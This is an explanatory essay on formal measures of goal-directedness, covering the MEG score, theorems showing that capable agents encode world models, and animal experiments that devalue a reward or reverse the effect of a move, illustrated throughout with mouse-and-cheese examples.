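If the cheese never moves, MEG gives the toy the highest possible score. The score distinguishes the lucky rule from goal-seeking only to the extent that the goal's location varies, just as the four-armed maze had to be rearranged to tell a cheese-seeker from a reflex.

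At r = 0.8 the toy scores 0.19, the same as the mouse that sees the cheese and goes to it 80% of the time. The toy can't see the cheese, but it also gets the cheese in 80% of trials, and nothing else affects the score in this maze.

The same is true of longer mazes in which the system can see where it is. MacDermott and colleagues find the best β by trial and error, raising it if the real system earns more utility than the model policy and lowering it if the system earns less. With utilities of 1 and −1, the 80% mouse averages 0.6 and the random policy averages 0, so β goes up until the model also averages 0.6. The average log probability under the model is β times the system's average utility, minus an amount that depends on β and the maze but not on the system. Any two policies with the same expected utility therefore get the same score for that goal. So MEG for a known goal measures performance,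 on a scale that shows how orderly a policy has to be to perform that well.

MacDermott and colleagues say they measure how likely it is that a policy's performance is an accident. This is right if "accident" means luck in random choices, but a fixed rule can also suit its surroundings by accident. If we treat the rock in the pipe as having "chosen" its size from ten possible sizes, only one of which fits, it scores log 10 = 2.30, the maximum. If ten widths of pipe were equally common, the same rock would fit one pipe in ten, as a rock of random size would, and it would score zero.

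### Reversing the floor

Ice has little effect on the score because MEG compares the mouse's aim with the other aims it could have taken. Suppose the mouse that sees the cheese moves where it aimed with probability p. Aiming at the cheese then succeeds with probability p, and aiming away from it succeeds with probability 1 − p. The difference between these probabilities shrinks from 1 to 2p − 1, but a larger β compensates, so the family still contains the same policies. A mouse that aims at the cheese 80% of the time on a floor with p = 0.75 reaches the cheese in only 65% of trials but still scores 0.19.

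The exception is p = 1/2, where both aims are equally good, the family shrinks to the random policy, and every mouse scores zero. The change is abrupt, so at p = 0.501 a mouse that always aims at the cheese scores 0.69, even though it gets the cheese only 50.1% of the time.

When p falls below one half, the floor reverses most moves, so a mouse that keeps aiming at the cheese chooses the worst action every time. Its score is still 0.69, because a very negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MEG is unsigned, so a policy that always takes the worst action for a goal scores as highly as one that always takes the best.

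MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed variant, though they use the unsigned one for simplicity:

signed MEG = MEG × the sign of (expected utility of π − expected utility of random choice).

The signed score of the mouse that keeps aiming at the cheese drops from 0.69 to −0.69 when the floor reverses. Everitt and colleagues' score similarly becomes negative when a model does worse than random choice, which they call anti-goal-directedness.

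Giving the score a sign also helps with the earlier mouse on ice, which couldn't see the cheese and learned only where it usually was. The toy always aims right, and q is the chance that the cheese is on the right. These are the signed scores in the same four settings.

| Setting | Adapting mouse | Clockwork toy |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.75, q = 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| p = 0.25, q = 0.9 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
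| p = 0.75, q = 0.1 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| p = 0.25, q = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The signs let the table reproduce the adaptation test; without them, all eight entries would be 0.69. The table also works for an experimenter who doesn't know whether the mouse likes cheese, because a mouse that hated cheese and adapted would score −0.69 in every row, while the toy's score changes sign.

The toy scores 0.69 in the top row although the cheese is on the right only 90% of the time, whereas the formula for the always-left toy gave 0.37 for a 90% share. The scores differ because the causal graphs differ. The formula was for a graph with an arrow from the cheese's position to the move, as there would be for an animal that could see the cheese, so it compared the toy with policies that follow the cheese. The graph for a mouse that can't see has no such arrow, and "always aim right" is the best policy available.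 A modeller who leaves out the arrow because a clockwork toy can't see therefore gives the toy the maximum score. MEG doesn't need labels that separate mechanisms from ordinary variables, but the modeller still has to decide what the system could have responded to.

### The walker beside the cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the score on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. A walker starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind carries the walker an extra square up, which makes walking close to the edge dangerous. The reward is 10 in the goal square, −10 in a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

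The walker's scores are much larger than the mouse's because they add up over a whole walk. If the walker has four possible moves at each step, each step can add at most log 4 = 1.39.

MacDermott and colleagues also wanted to score systems whose goal nobody knows, such as a content recommender that may be trying to change its users' preferences. For an unknown goal, MEG is the highest score that any goal in a chosen class gives. The mouse example has effectively only three goals to try (getting the cheese, avoiding it and not caring), but a grid allows far more. In CliffWorld, they used a small neural network to assign a utility to each square, and adjusted the network and β together until the resulting policy predicted the walker as well as possible.

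One experiment made the task easier by extending the goal region along the top row and down the far column, and scored the best policy for each version.

| Length of goal region | Score for the true reward | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The middle column falls because success becomes weaker evidence that the system was trying as more policies succeed. Suppose the mouse in the four-armed maze always goes to the same arm, and that arm has cheese. If no other arm has any, its score for cheese is log 4 = 1.39. If two arms have cheese, the most random policy that always gets it chooses each of them with probability one half, so the score is log 4 − log 2 = 0.69. With three cheesy arms the score is 0.29, and with four it is zero.

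But for the goal "reach that particular arm", the score stays at 1.39 throughout. MacDermott and colleagues explain the right-hand column the same way. The best policy heads for the nearest goal squares even when other goal squares would do, so it looks strongly directed at those squares alone.

They summarise the middle column as a decrease. The score does fall as the region grows from length 1 to 3, but it rises from 16.8 to 18.9 at length 4. The definition allows this. Each row has a different reward and a different best policy, and the score depends on how hard it is to earn as much as that policy does. That difficulty need not fall with each added square. Four lengths on one small grid are also too few to establish a trend.

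The top row is also odd because the search found a score of only 34.3, below the true reward's 37.8. The best goal in a class can't score lower than the true one if the class contains it, and a network that can assign any utility to any square should be able to come very close to the true reward. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the search can get stuck, so its result is only a lower bound on the best score. The 34.3 is an average over several runs, with a spread of 2.6, much wider than in the other rows.

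In their other experiment, the walker makes a random move with probability ε and otherwise the best one.

| ε | Score for the true reward | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the moves become more random, as they should, but the middle column falls surprisingly early. A walker with no random moves scores 37.8, while one that makes the best move at least nine times in ten scores 2.4. The likely reason is the cliff. The score depends only on the reward earned, and a few random steps near the edge lose so much reward that a much less orderly policy could earn as little. A goal that puts less weight on the cliff penalises the same mistakes less, which would explain why the best goal found still scores 26.1. So a low score for the intended goal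 can mean that the system makes rare but serious mistakes, and an observer who took 2.4 to mean that the walker was barely pursuing the goal would be badly wrong.

### Which variables to measure

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends heavily on which variables the supposed goal concerns. At one extreme, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes. They therefore advise against measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces, and suggest choosing variables that exclude the system's actions.

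In a very small maze this precaution isn't enough. On three squares without ice, the final square always shows which move the toy made. If the cheese is equally often on each side, the toy that always goes left scores zero for cheese, but it scores 0.69 for "end up on the left". Putting the ice back doesn't change this score, and "it goes left" and "it wants to be on the left" are again the same prediction.

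An observer can also miss the variable that matters. A mouse that goes to the cheese on whichever side it appears scores 0.69 for cheese but zero for its position, since it ends up on each side half the time. Anyone who measured only position would take it for a random walker. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that MEG measures the evidence of a goal that a set of variables provides, and that a system without such evidence may still have a goal.

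One of their theorems shows when a system will seem to pursue a means as an end. Suppose a system's choice affects a target only through an intermediate variable, and that once we know this variable, we can learn nothing more about the target from the choice. The system then scores at least as highly for the intermediate variable as for the target. The proof gives each intermediate state a utility equal to the average utility of the outcomes that follow from it. The mouse on ice that can't see the cheese is an example, because its aim affects its chance of getting cheese only through its position. It must therefore score at least as highly for its position as for cheese, and it scores 0.69 for both.

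MacDermott and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a system directed at next week must also appear directed at tomorrow, so we needn't look arbitrarily far ahead to detect that a goal exists. But it is a drawback for someone who wants to know what the goal is, and the test for terminal edges does better there. Kenton and colleagues could tell a mouse that wanted cheese from one that also liked the warm square by cutting the link between position and cheese, whereas MEG in the original setting doesn't distinguish them.

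The score also depends on which situations the system encounters. Imagine two mice that follow the same rule in every room except the first. One turns left into a long maze, where it tracks down cheese at every fork, and the other turns right into an empty room. Each mouse would behave like the other if someone moved it to where the other is, but the first has a high score and the second has a score near zero. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the scores of two almost identical policies can differ by any amount.

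Calculating MEG requires access to the environment. A record of the system's behaviour can stand in for its policy, but the record alone isn't enough, because the calculation also depends on how well other policies would have done. The calculation may be infeasible in large environments, and the experiments so far have been small.

### Mazes where no choice matters

Rajcic and Søgaard test the definition on a series of awkward mazes. The simplest has no cheese, so all strategies are equally good at getting cheese, and wandering at random is as good as the best pursuit of it. They object that on this definition any system is goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

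This is a fair objection to the verbal definition, that a system has a goal to the extent that optimising the goal predicts its behaviour, but it doesn't hold against the formula. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is zero whenever the system's decisions can't affect the utility, because the family then contains only the random policy, which can't predict better than itself. Rajcic and Søgaard partly concede this in a footnote, but add that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in such a maze, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no goal. They are right, and MacDermott and colleagues would agree. A score of 0 is evidence of indifference to cheese if the highest possible score is 0.69, but it isn't evidence either way if the highest possible score is also 0. Anyone who reports a MEG score should therefore report the highest attainable score with it.

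Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the theorem may also handle the stone that craves cheese, but they think it may fail for their next case, in which a black hole replaces the cheese. Whichever way the mouse goes, it ends up in the black hole. Whether its choices "affect" the outcome depends on how we draw the graph, because the choices could lead to different states that happen to have the same utility. They conclude that the verdict depends on our underlying ontology.

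The score is zero on either drawing, and we don't need the theorem to show it. If every policy earns the same utility, then acting at random is the most random policy that earns it, however many different states the mouse passes through on its way in. The score was zero for the same reason when all four arms of the maze had cheese. It would change only if the goal did, for example if the mouse wanted to enter the black hole from the left.

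Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that Everitt and colleagues' score could help with the stone and the black hole, because it compares a system with the best it could do given its abilities. But in both cases the actual, random and best possible results are all equal, so the formula divides zero by zero. An undefined score is arguably less misleading than a zero, but it doesn't show whether the stone has the cheese as a goal.

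### Finer goals and a second mouse

Deciding how finely to describe a goal is harder, and the formal properties of MEG don't solve this problem. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether wanting cheese and olives, but not cheese alone, counts as wanting cheese. They also ask whether a mouse that wants to obtain cheese would be satisfied with the legal rights to it. Their third question is how to tell a player who wants to win a tennis match from one who wants to win by a certain margin.

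MEG tends to give higher scores to more detailed descriptions of a goal. When goals may concern more variables, the search has more goals to choose from, so the highest score can rise but never fall. In the maze with two cheesy arms, the mouse that always used the same arm scored 0.69 for cheese and 1.39 for cheese in that arm. The mouse may prefer that arm, or it may want any cheese and go there out of habit. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalising complicated goals as an alternative to restricting the variables, and Orseau and colleagues applied such a penalty through their prior weights, but someone then has to set its size.

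An experimenter could tell those two goals apart by taking the cheese out of the usual arm, though no series of such changes can rule out every refinement. Usually the experimenter only needs to decide among the few goals that would lead to different behaviour in the situations that matter.

The last maze has two mice and one cheese. Neither mouse knows where it is, but each can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision, and they decide simultaneously. Each decision therefore affects the other, so the graph contains a loop. Ordinary causal graphs don't allow loops, because each variable must be calculated after its causes.

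The loop seems to come from how the situation is described. If the mice move at the same moment, neither can react to the other's move, and if they do react, one glance comes before another. Giving each moment its own variables removes the loop, just as a policy could depend on the effects of actions through earlier trials.

The rest of the objection is more serious. Suppose the mice are competing, and mouse B sees mouse A turn away from the smell. A may be bluffing or may have a poor nose, and B's best move depends on which. To compute B's score, we have to ask what B would have earned with other policies. If A's rule is fixed, we can treat A as part of the maze and compute the score as usual. But if A learns from what B does, A would have behaved differently under each policy, so there is no single maze in which to compare them. If we hold the customers' policy fixed, the baker who gives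 full weight for the sake of his reputation scores zero for earnings, so MEG fails to detect that he is pursuing them, just as Kenton and colleagues' procedure does.

Game theory has methods for such cases, which split a problem into smaller games and look for a combination of policies that no player would want to change. Rajcic and Søgaard note that the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Another approach takes one mouse's point of view and models its beliefs about the other mouse, but these include beliefs about the first mouse's beliefs, and so on. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that mutual influence makes goal-directedness computationally intractable to model. This is probably true of any exact score for a large economy or a crowd of AI systems, but it is too strong for two mice with one left-or-right choice each, where there are only four pairs of moves to consider.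 They also caution that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

Looking inside the system might avoid some of these difficulties. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that if researchers could reverse-engineer a network's algorithm, they might see which variables it is directed at, in a way that would still hold in new situations. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt this. They trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that many different sets of weights can serve the same goal, so a goal has no unique signature in the weights.

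The experiment is weak support for such a broad conclusion. Raw weights are about the hardest place to look, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the list of weights but not what the network does. Interpretability researchers more often examine a network's internal activity while it processes an input. The two tasks were also just ways of sorting points, which are hardly goals in the sense that matters for a mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard make a better argument with the mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Nothing inside that mouse would refer to cheese, and an observer would have to know what is yellow in its surroundings to say what it was after.

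They propose watching systems act in realistic simulations with other agents and looking for features such as persistence under changing conditions, instead of trying to measure goals. They don't object to scores like MEG as practical tools, provided users state the assumptions and stay within suitable settings.

### Scoring behaviour in changed environments

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the main drawback of MEG, which is that a goal that predicts well in one situation may not predict well in another. They think running MEG on interventions might fix this, but they leave that to future work. No one appears to have published such an extension by October 2026.

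The existing formula is nearly enough for the mouse on ice. Suppose we make the floor and the cheese's usual place ordinary variables in the graph, with arrows to the mouse's aim, and let all four settings occur equally often, each lasting long enough for a mouse to learn about it. The adapting mouse takes the better aim in every setting and scores 0.69. The toy takes the better aim in half of them, as a random chooser would, and scores zero, so even the unsigned measure now separates the two. The remaining difficulty, which Kenton and colleagues also face, is that someone has to choose the changes, decide how often each should occur, and be able to make them.

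*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related method for trained agents in situations unlike their training. The agents learn to pursue objects of various colours and shapes in successive stages, then choose between pairs of objects. The method gives each object a score and uses the Boltzmann formula for two options, in which the probability that the agent chooses A over B depends only on the difference between their scores. To check the fit, the researchers divide the choices into four parts, calculate the scores from three, and measure how often those scores predict which object the agent picks more often in the fourth.

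An arbitrary set of habits would usually fail to fit the formula. If an agent picks A over B 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at odds of 16 to 1, or about 94% of the time. An agent that fit this pattern for many objects would have consistent preferences outside its training, which MEG by itself can't show. But a fixed rule that reacted more strongly to red than to yellow, and to yellow than to green, could fit it too, because the effects of the agent's moves never change across these choices.

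## A mouse that can be given many goals

Each mouse so far has had at most one goal, and the observer has had to work out what it was. Language models and some robots instead accept a goal as an instruction. A mouse like that on the ice would understand "end up on the left" as well as "get the cheese". The clockwork toy always aims right, so it fails when the goal is the left-hand square. A mouse that does well on a long list of goals, or after many changes to its surroundings, must have something internal that the toy lacks. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems about what that is.

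Both new theorems show how to infer a system's world model, an estimate of what leads to what, from its policy and a known goal. Planning instead derives a policy from a goal and a world model, while guessing a triangle's favourite balloon means inferring a goal from the triangle's policy and a known grid. Because the theorems assume the goal is known, they can't be used to find out which goal a system has.

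### Doing well after announced changes

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that is told how its surroundings have changed but gets no practice in the new conditions. They measure its regret, or shortfall in expected utility. Each change is local, meaning it replaces a variable's value with something that depends on that value alone, for example by fixing or flipping it. An experimenter can also mix changes, making one with some probability and another otherwise.

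Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent has zero regret under every such mixture, its policies determine the causal graph, with all its probabilities, for every variable that influences the utility. If the regret is small but not zero, the policies determine an approximate causal model. The model's errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may lack weak causal links. Conversely, anyone who has the causal model can work out good policies for all these changes.

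A mouse choosing between two covered dishes shows how the proof works. The cheese is in the right dish with probability q = 0.9, which the mouse knows and the observer doesn't. The experimenter announces that she will leave the cheese where it is with probability m and otherwise move it to the left dish. The cheese is then on the right with probability mq, so a mouse with zero regret goes right only when mq is above one half. As the experimenter raises m from zero, the mouse switches from left to right at m = 0.556, so the observer can calculate that q = 1/(2 × 0.556) = 0.9.

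If the mouse ignores gains below 0.10, it may switch anywhere between m = 0.50 and m = 0.61, and the observer's estimate of q may be anywhere from 0.82 to 1. If it ignores only gains below 0.01, the estimate lies between 0.89 and 0.91.

The model has to be causal because some changes break correlations. Suppose a bell usually rings when the cheese is on the right, and the experimenter announces that today she will ring it herself. If the bell triggers the machine that puts out the cheese, the mouse should go right. If the machine rings the bell after putting out the cheese, today's ring is uninformative and the mouse should go to the cheese's usual place. Past records of bells and cheese could be the same in both cases, so a mouse that chooses well after the announcement must have some other way to tell them apart.

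The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent's choice must not affect anything else that the utility depends on. The dishes meet this condition, but the ice doesn't, because the mouse's aim affects its chance of cheese through its position.
- No single policy may be best in all circumstances. If both dishes always held cheese, even the clockwork toy would have zero regret.
- The observer must know the utility and have a complete enough list of variables to include every common cause.
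- The result holds for "almost all" tasks, which excludes finely tuned coincidences such as a variable that changes how widely results vary but never their average.

Richens and Everitt expected the result to hold without the first condition, which they adopted mainly to simplify the proofs. A later paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) claims in its title that such agents learn causal world models "even under mediation".

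A system can pass the adaptation test without having had a causal model beforehand. A mouse that only tallies which aim has brought cheese can pass, because its information about the new floor comes from the new trials. Richens and Everitt allow for this. For systems that receive new data, they require only that the old and new data together be enough to identify the causal model.

### Recovering the slip rate from choices

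Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the surroundings fixed and vary the goal. An instructor builds each goal from steps such as "eventually reach the middle" and "next, be on the left", put in sequence or offered as alternatives. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible. For example, if δ = 0.2 and the best policy achieves a goal half the time, the agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

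Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues prove that if n is greater than 1, the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of every such probability, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For small δ and large n, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. The proof assumes a finite number of states, fixed probabilities, at least two actions, and a way to get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never chooses at random. It makes no assumptions about how the agent was trained or built.

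To try this on the ice, we have to let the mouse walk back to the middle after each move. We then offer it a choice between two goals, "slip at most k times in 20 moves" and "slip more than k times in 20 moves". The mouse announces its choice with its first move, right for "at most k" and left for "more than k". It then has to aim right 20 times, and only those moves count. The mouse can't influence how often it slips, so all it can do is choose the likelier goal.

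With p = 0.75, each move has a 0.25 chance of being a slip.

| k | Chance of at most k slips | Chance of more than k slips | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.77 | More than k |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.59 | More than k |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most k |
| 6 | 0.79 | 0.21 | At most k |

As we raise k from zero, a good chooser changes its choice between k = 4 and k = 5. Dividing 5 by 20 gives a slip rate of 0.25. An observer could work out this rate from only the first move in each game, without ever seeing the mouse slip.

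This is the construction in Richens and colleagues' proof, with a slip as the measured transition. Each of the 20 tries takes two steps (getting to the middle and aiming right, then landing on the required side), and the announcement adds one, so the goal has a depth of 41. For a mouse that always chooses best, the formula limits the error to √(0.375 ÷ 40), or about 0.10. The published algorithm subtracts one half from 5 before dividing by 20. The result, 0.225, is a little low but well within the limit.

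The limit is looser than it needs to be for a perfect chooser, because only slip rates between about 0.23 and 0.28 would make it switch at this point. With 200 moves, the range narrows to between 0.248 and 0.253. Even a poor chooser's switch is informative. A mouse guaranteed only to do at least half as well as possible could choose wrongly at k = 4 or k = 5, but not at k = 3 or k = 6. It must therefore first choose "at most k" at 4, 5 or 6, which puts the estimate between 0.20 and 0.30.

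### What a single move leaves out

The formula is useless for goals with only one step, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method would do better. Even if an agent makes the best choice for every goal it has to reach on its next step, its policy puts no limits on the transition probabilities.

On the ice, a mouse told to go right should aim right whenever p is above one half. It makes the same choices at p = 0.51 as at p = 0.99, so we can infer from them only that p is above one half. Even that inference depends on our assumption that both aims slip equally often. Without it, we can infer only that aiming left was no more likely to take the mouse right, which could be true on a floor where neither aim often succeeds.

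Each trial in the adaptation test on ice had only one move, so a mouse could pass in all four settings by registering only whether p and q were on the same side of one half. That is enough to distinguish it from the clockwork toy, but it is very little information for the mouse to hold. An online essay on how much information an optimal policy contains about its environment gives an answer for a single goal, which holds for any non-constant reward. In the simplest case, where an observer initially considers the two aims equally likely to be better, seeing which aim the mouse uses provides one bit of information.

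The mouse with the covered dishes also made one choice at a time, yet its choices revealed q exactly. Each new value of m changed how large q had to be for the right-hand dish to be better, just as each new k changes how large the slip rate has to be. An observer learns a precise number from yes-or-no choices by changing either the surroundings or the goal to move the threshold.

### How wide the range of goals must be

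The theorem requires a system to do well on every goal of depth 41, which no real system does, but the proof uses far fewer goals. There are only 21 values of k for the 20 moves, and an observer who halves the range each time can find the switch with about five questions. These goals are strange, though. A robot that is excellent at fetching cups might never have learned to choose between "slip at most four times" and "slip more than four times", and its skill with cups doesn't guarantee that it would choose well. Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of simple tasks would also be sufficient, but they leave identifying them to future work.

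The experiments tested agents that break the theorem's main condition. The agents were trained on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the formula gave no guarantee of accuracy. A simplified version of the procedure, which compares runs of successes with runs of failures, still recovered the probabilities fairly well. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 200, but no further at depth 600. For agents with only 500 steps, it stayed above 0.15 at every depth, presumably because they had learned too little about the world for deeper goals to help.

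These results show that the extraction procedure works even when the agents are incompetent. Although the procedure had no access to the agents' model, Richens and colleagues had built the agents to learn one and plan with it, so the results don't show that systems without an explicit model develop a hidden one.

Other work from 2026 addresses the remaining conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) states in its title that the conclusion also applies to agents that can't see everything. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) cites both theorems and presents further "selection theorems" for decisions under uncertainty.

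### A card with the answers on it

A printed card could pass the slip test. It would need 21 lines, with "more than k" for k = 0 to 4 and "at most k" for the rest. An observer who read the card's answers would recover a slip rate of about one quarter, so the card has a world model of that part of the ice in the theorem's sense. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the information in a policy, not how a system stores it. Whoever printed the card had to know the slip rate, or at least the right answers.

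The usual reply to the lookup table is that it would be too big. An online essay on what environment properties select agents for world modeling grants that an infinite table could impersonate an agent perfectly, but points out that real models have limited memory. Twenty moves can produce about a million different sequences of slips and successes, and a goal may accept any selection of them, so the number of possible goals has more than 300,000 digits. No table could list them all, but a short program could store the number 0.25 and calculate the odds. The reply is convincing for a system that handles the whole range of goals, but much weaker for one that has answered only 21 questions, so it matters how the examiner picked the goals.

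Even a system that handles the whole range needn't consult a model. A reader can work out a train's speed from a timetable, but the timetable doesn't use that speed for anything. Richens and colleagues are clear that they have shown only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it, though the title of their paper's conference version, *General agents need world models*, could suggest that the agent consults its model before acting. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term remains ambiguous and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model.

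This result is still stronger than the best-known earlier one, Conant and Ashby's 1970 good regulator theorem, which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. As both DeepMind papers point out, a rule that gives the same action in every state can count as a model under that theorem. The clockwork toy would count as one, although no one could recover the slip rate from it.

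The card also has a fixed rule. If p drops to 0.6, the slip rate rises to 0.4 and the right place to switch moves to between k = 7 and k = 8, but the card still switches between 4 and 5. Success with many goals on one floor therefore doesn't show that a system would adapt to a different floor. Richens and colleagues argue that coping with new surroundings takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. In a room with the bell and the cheese machine, a mouse that knew how often the two go together could pursue any goal without knowing which one sets off the other.

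Changing the floor can also help show whether a system uses a stored slip rate. Suppose a mouse has learned to bet well on both 10 and 20 moves. After p drops to 0.6, it practises only the 20-move bets until it switches in the right place, and we then test it on the 10-move bets. If it calculates both answers from one estimate of the slip rate, it will switch between k = 3 and k = 4 without further practice. If it has memorised a separate answer for each bet, it will keep switching between k = 1 and k = 2, as it did on the old floor.

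## Animals tested by spoiling the food or reversing the effect of a move

A hungry rat that gets a food pellet for pressing a lever will soon press it repeatedly. It may press because it wants pellets and has learned that pressing produces them. Or the lever may simply trigger the movement, because food has so often followed pressing. Psychologists try to tell these possibilities apart by changing how much the rat values the pellets or what pressing does.

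Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for calling an animal's action goal-directed in "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990). *GOALIATH*, a later paper on theories of goals, summarises the belief criterion as requiring evidence that the animal knows how its behaviour is related to the outcome, and the desire criterion as requiring evidence that it wants the outcome. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), Heyes and Dickinson explain that watching the animal in its usual surroundings isn't enough, because evolution has fitted animals to those surroundings, so behaviour with no beliefs or desires behind it will look rational there. Researchers can expose such behaviour only in circumstances that differ from the usual ones.

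Changing the ice under the mouse tests for the belief, because it changes what each aim leads to. Moving the cheese comes closer to testing for the desire, because it makes the right-hand square worthless, but the cheese itself is as good as before. Spoiling the cheese would test for the desire more directly, because the maze would stay the same and the mouse would have to stop caring about something it used to work for.

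### Spoiling the food

Psychologists call this kind of test outcome devaluation. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, described two experiments in which they trained hungry rats to press a lever. The procedure has three stages:

1. The rats learn to press the lever for sucrose pellets.
2. Away from the lever, some of the rats eat pellets and then receive an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them ill. After several such pairings they eat fewer pellets. A comparison group gets the same pellets and the same illness, but at separate times, and goes on eating.
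3. All the rats return to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and the experimenter counts their presses.

Rats that have come to dislike the pellets press the lever less than the comparison group. They have never pressed it and then felt ill, so they must be combining two things they learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that the pellets are no longer worth having.

The test supports this conclusion only if it runs without food. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains that withholding the food prevents further learning. If pellets kept arriving, a rat might press the lever, taste something nauseating and press less the next time. That could happen even if bad results merely weakened whatever movement came before them.

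This makes devaluation a stricter test in one respect than changing the ice and waiting for the mouse to learn. The one-line rule "aim the same way if that brought cheese, and the other way if it didn't" adapted to the reversed floor because each trial supplied a new result. It would fail here because no press brings food to any rat during the test, so the rule would treat spoiled and good pellets alike. Rats in both groups will probably give up gradually when no food arrives, which is why the experimenter compares the groups instead of asking whether pressing declines.

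The following year, Adams reported that the result depended on how much the rats had practised. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after he spoiled the pellets. Rats that had made 500 rewarded presses still pressed about as much as rats whose pellets were good. Before he spoiled the pellets, both groups pressed the lever and ate what came out, so an observer would have had no reason to think they pressed for different reasons. The difference appeared only after the pellets lost their value, just as the mouse and the clockwork toy succeeded equally often until someone changed the floor.

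Researchers call the longer-trained rats' pressing a habit, meaning that the lever and its surroundings trigger it whether or not the rat still wants the pellets. A habit is a fixed rule, at least during the test, but its fit to the rat's surroundings isn't accidental, because the rat learned to press when pressing brought pellets it liked. The frozen network likewise always goes left because the cheese was always on the left in training. Unlike the network, the rat can still learn, so its pressing may well fade once it tastes the spoiled pellets again.

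### A runway where the food retreats

Reversing the effect of a move is harder with a living animal than in a program, but Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, did this with a motor and photocells. He put hungry cockerel chicks, one at a time, in a long, narrow runway with a food cup they had learned to eat from. The photocells tracked the chick, and the motor moved the cup in the direction the chick walked. The cup moved twice as far as the chick for 20 chicks and half as far for 20 others.

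Suppose the cup starts at a distance d. If a chick in the first group walks a distance x towards it, the cup retreats by 2x, and the gap becomes

d − x + 2x = d + x.

If the chick walks x away from the cup, the cup follows it by 2x and the gap becomes d + x − 2x = d − x. A chick that starts 7.6 cm from the cup therefore reaches it by walking 7.6 cm away from it. In the other group, walking x towards the cup leaves a gap of d − x/2, so the chick has to walk twice as far as usual to reach it. The cup moved for both groups, but only the first group faced a reversal like the one on the worst of the icy floors.

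For half the chicks in each group, only the cup moved. For the rest, Hershberger moved a box that surrounded the chick and held the cup, so that everything the chick could see moved together. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, and a trial counted as a success if the chick reached the food within a minute.

| What moved with the chick | Successes when it moved half as far | Successes when it moved twice as far |
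|---|---|---|
| The cup alone | 99% | 35% |
| Everything the chick could see | 94% | 22% |

Most of the chicks facing the reversal ran after the cup and drove it away. Some ran so fast that they slipped and fell. When Hershberger turned the motor off at the end, every group reached the cup in at least 96% of trials, so the chicks were still hungry and able to walk.

The chicks behaved much like the thermostat after the landlord replaced its heater with a cooler. Each step that should have closed the gap widened it, and the wider gap led to more steps. Hershberger had predicted this from William Powers's theory that organisms carry out their intentions through negative feedback. On his account, a chick can choose which object it wants to see looming larger, but its leg movements follow automatically from the difference between what it wants to see and what it sees. Hershberger therefore credits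 the chick with an intention, but he thinks it can't choose the muscular activity that would carry out that intention when the usual relation between walking and seeing is reversed.

Heyes and Dickinson conclude that the chick did not walk towards the food because it believed that approaching would get it there. If it had, a hundred trials of evidence to the contrary should have changed its behaviour. The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks did reach the food in about 30% of trials, which might have been enough to sustain the belief. In reply, Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food and had begun to peck at it. The experimenters then arranged that any peck would cancel the food. The pigeon kept pecking until the signal, no longer followed by food, lost its attraction. Once the pecking stopped,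 the food returned, the signal became attractive again, and the pigeon resumed pecking. It went through two full cycles in 40 trials.

Occasional success at pecking can't explain why the pigeon returned to it, because food that arrived when the bird held off brought the pecking back. This reply is strong for the pigeon but weaker for the chicks, which were a different species performing a different action. Some of the chicks' behaviour also suggests that they had learned more than their success rate shows.

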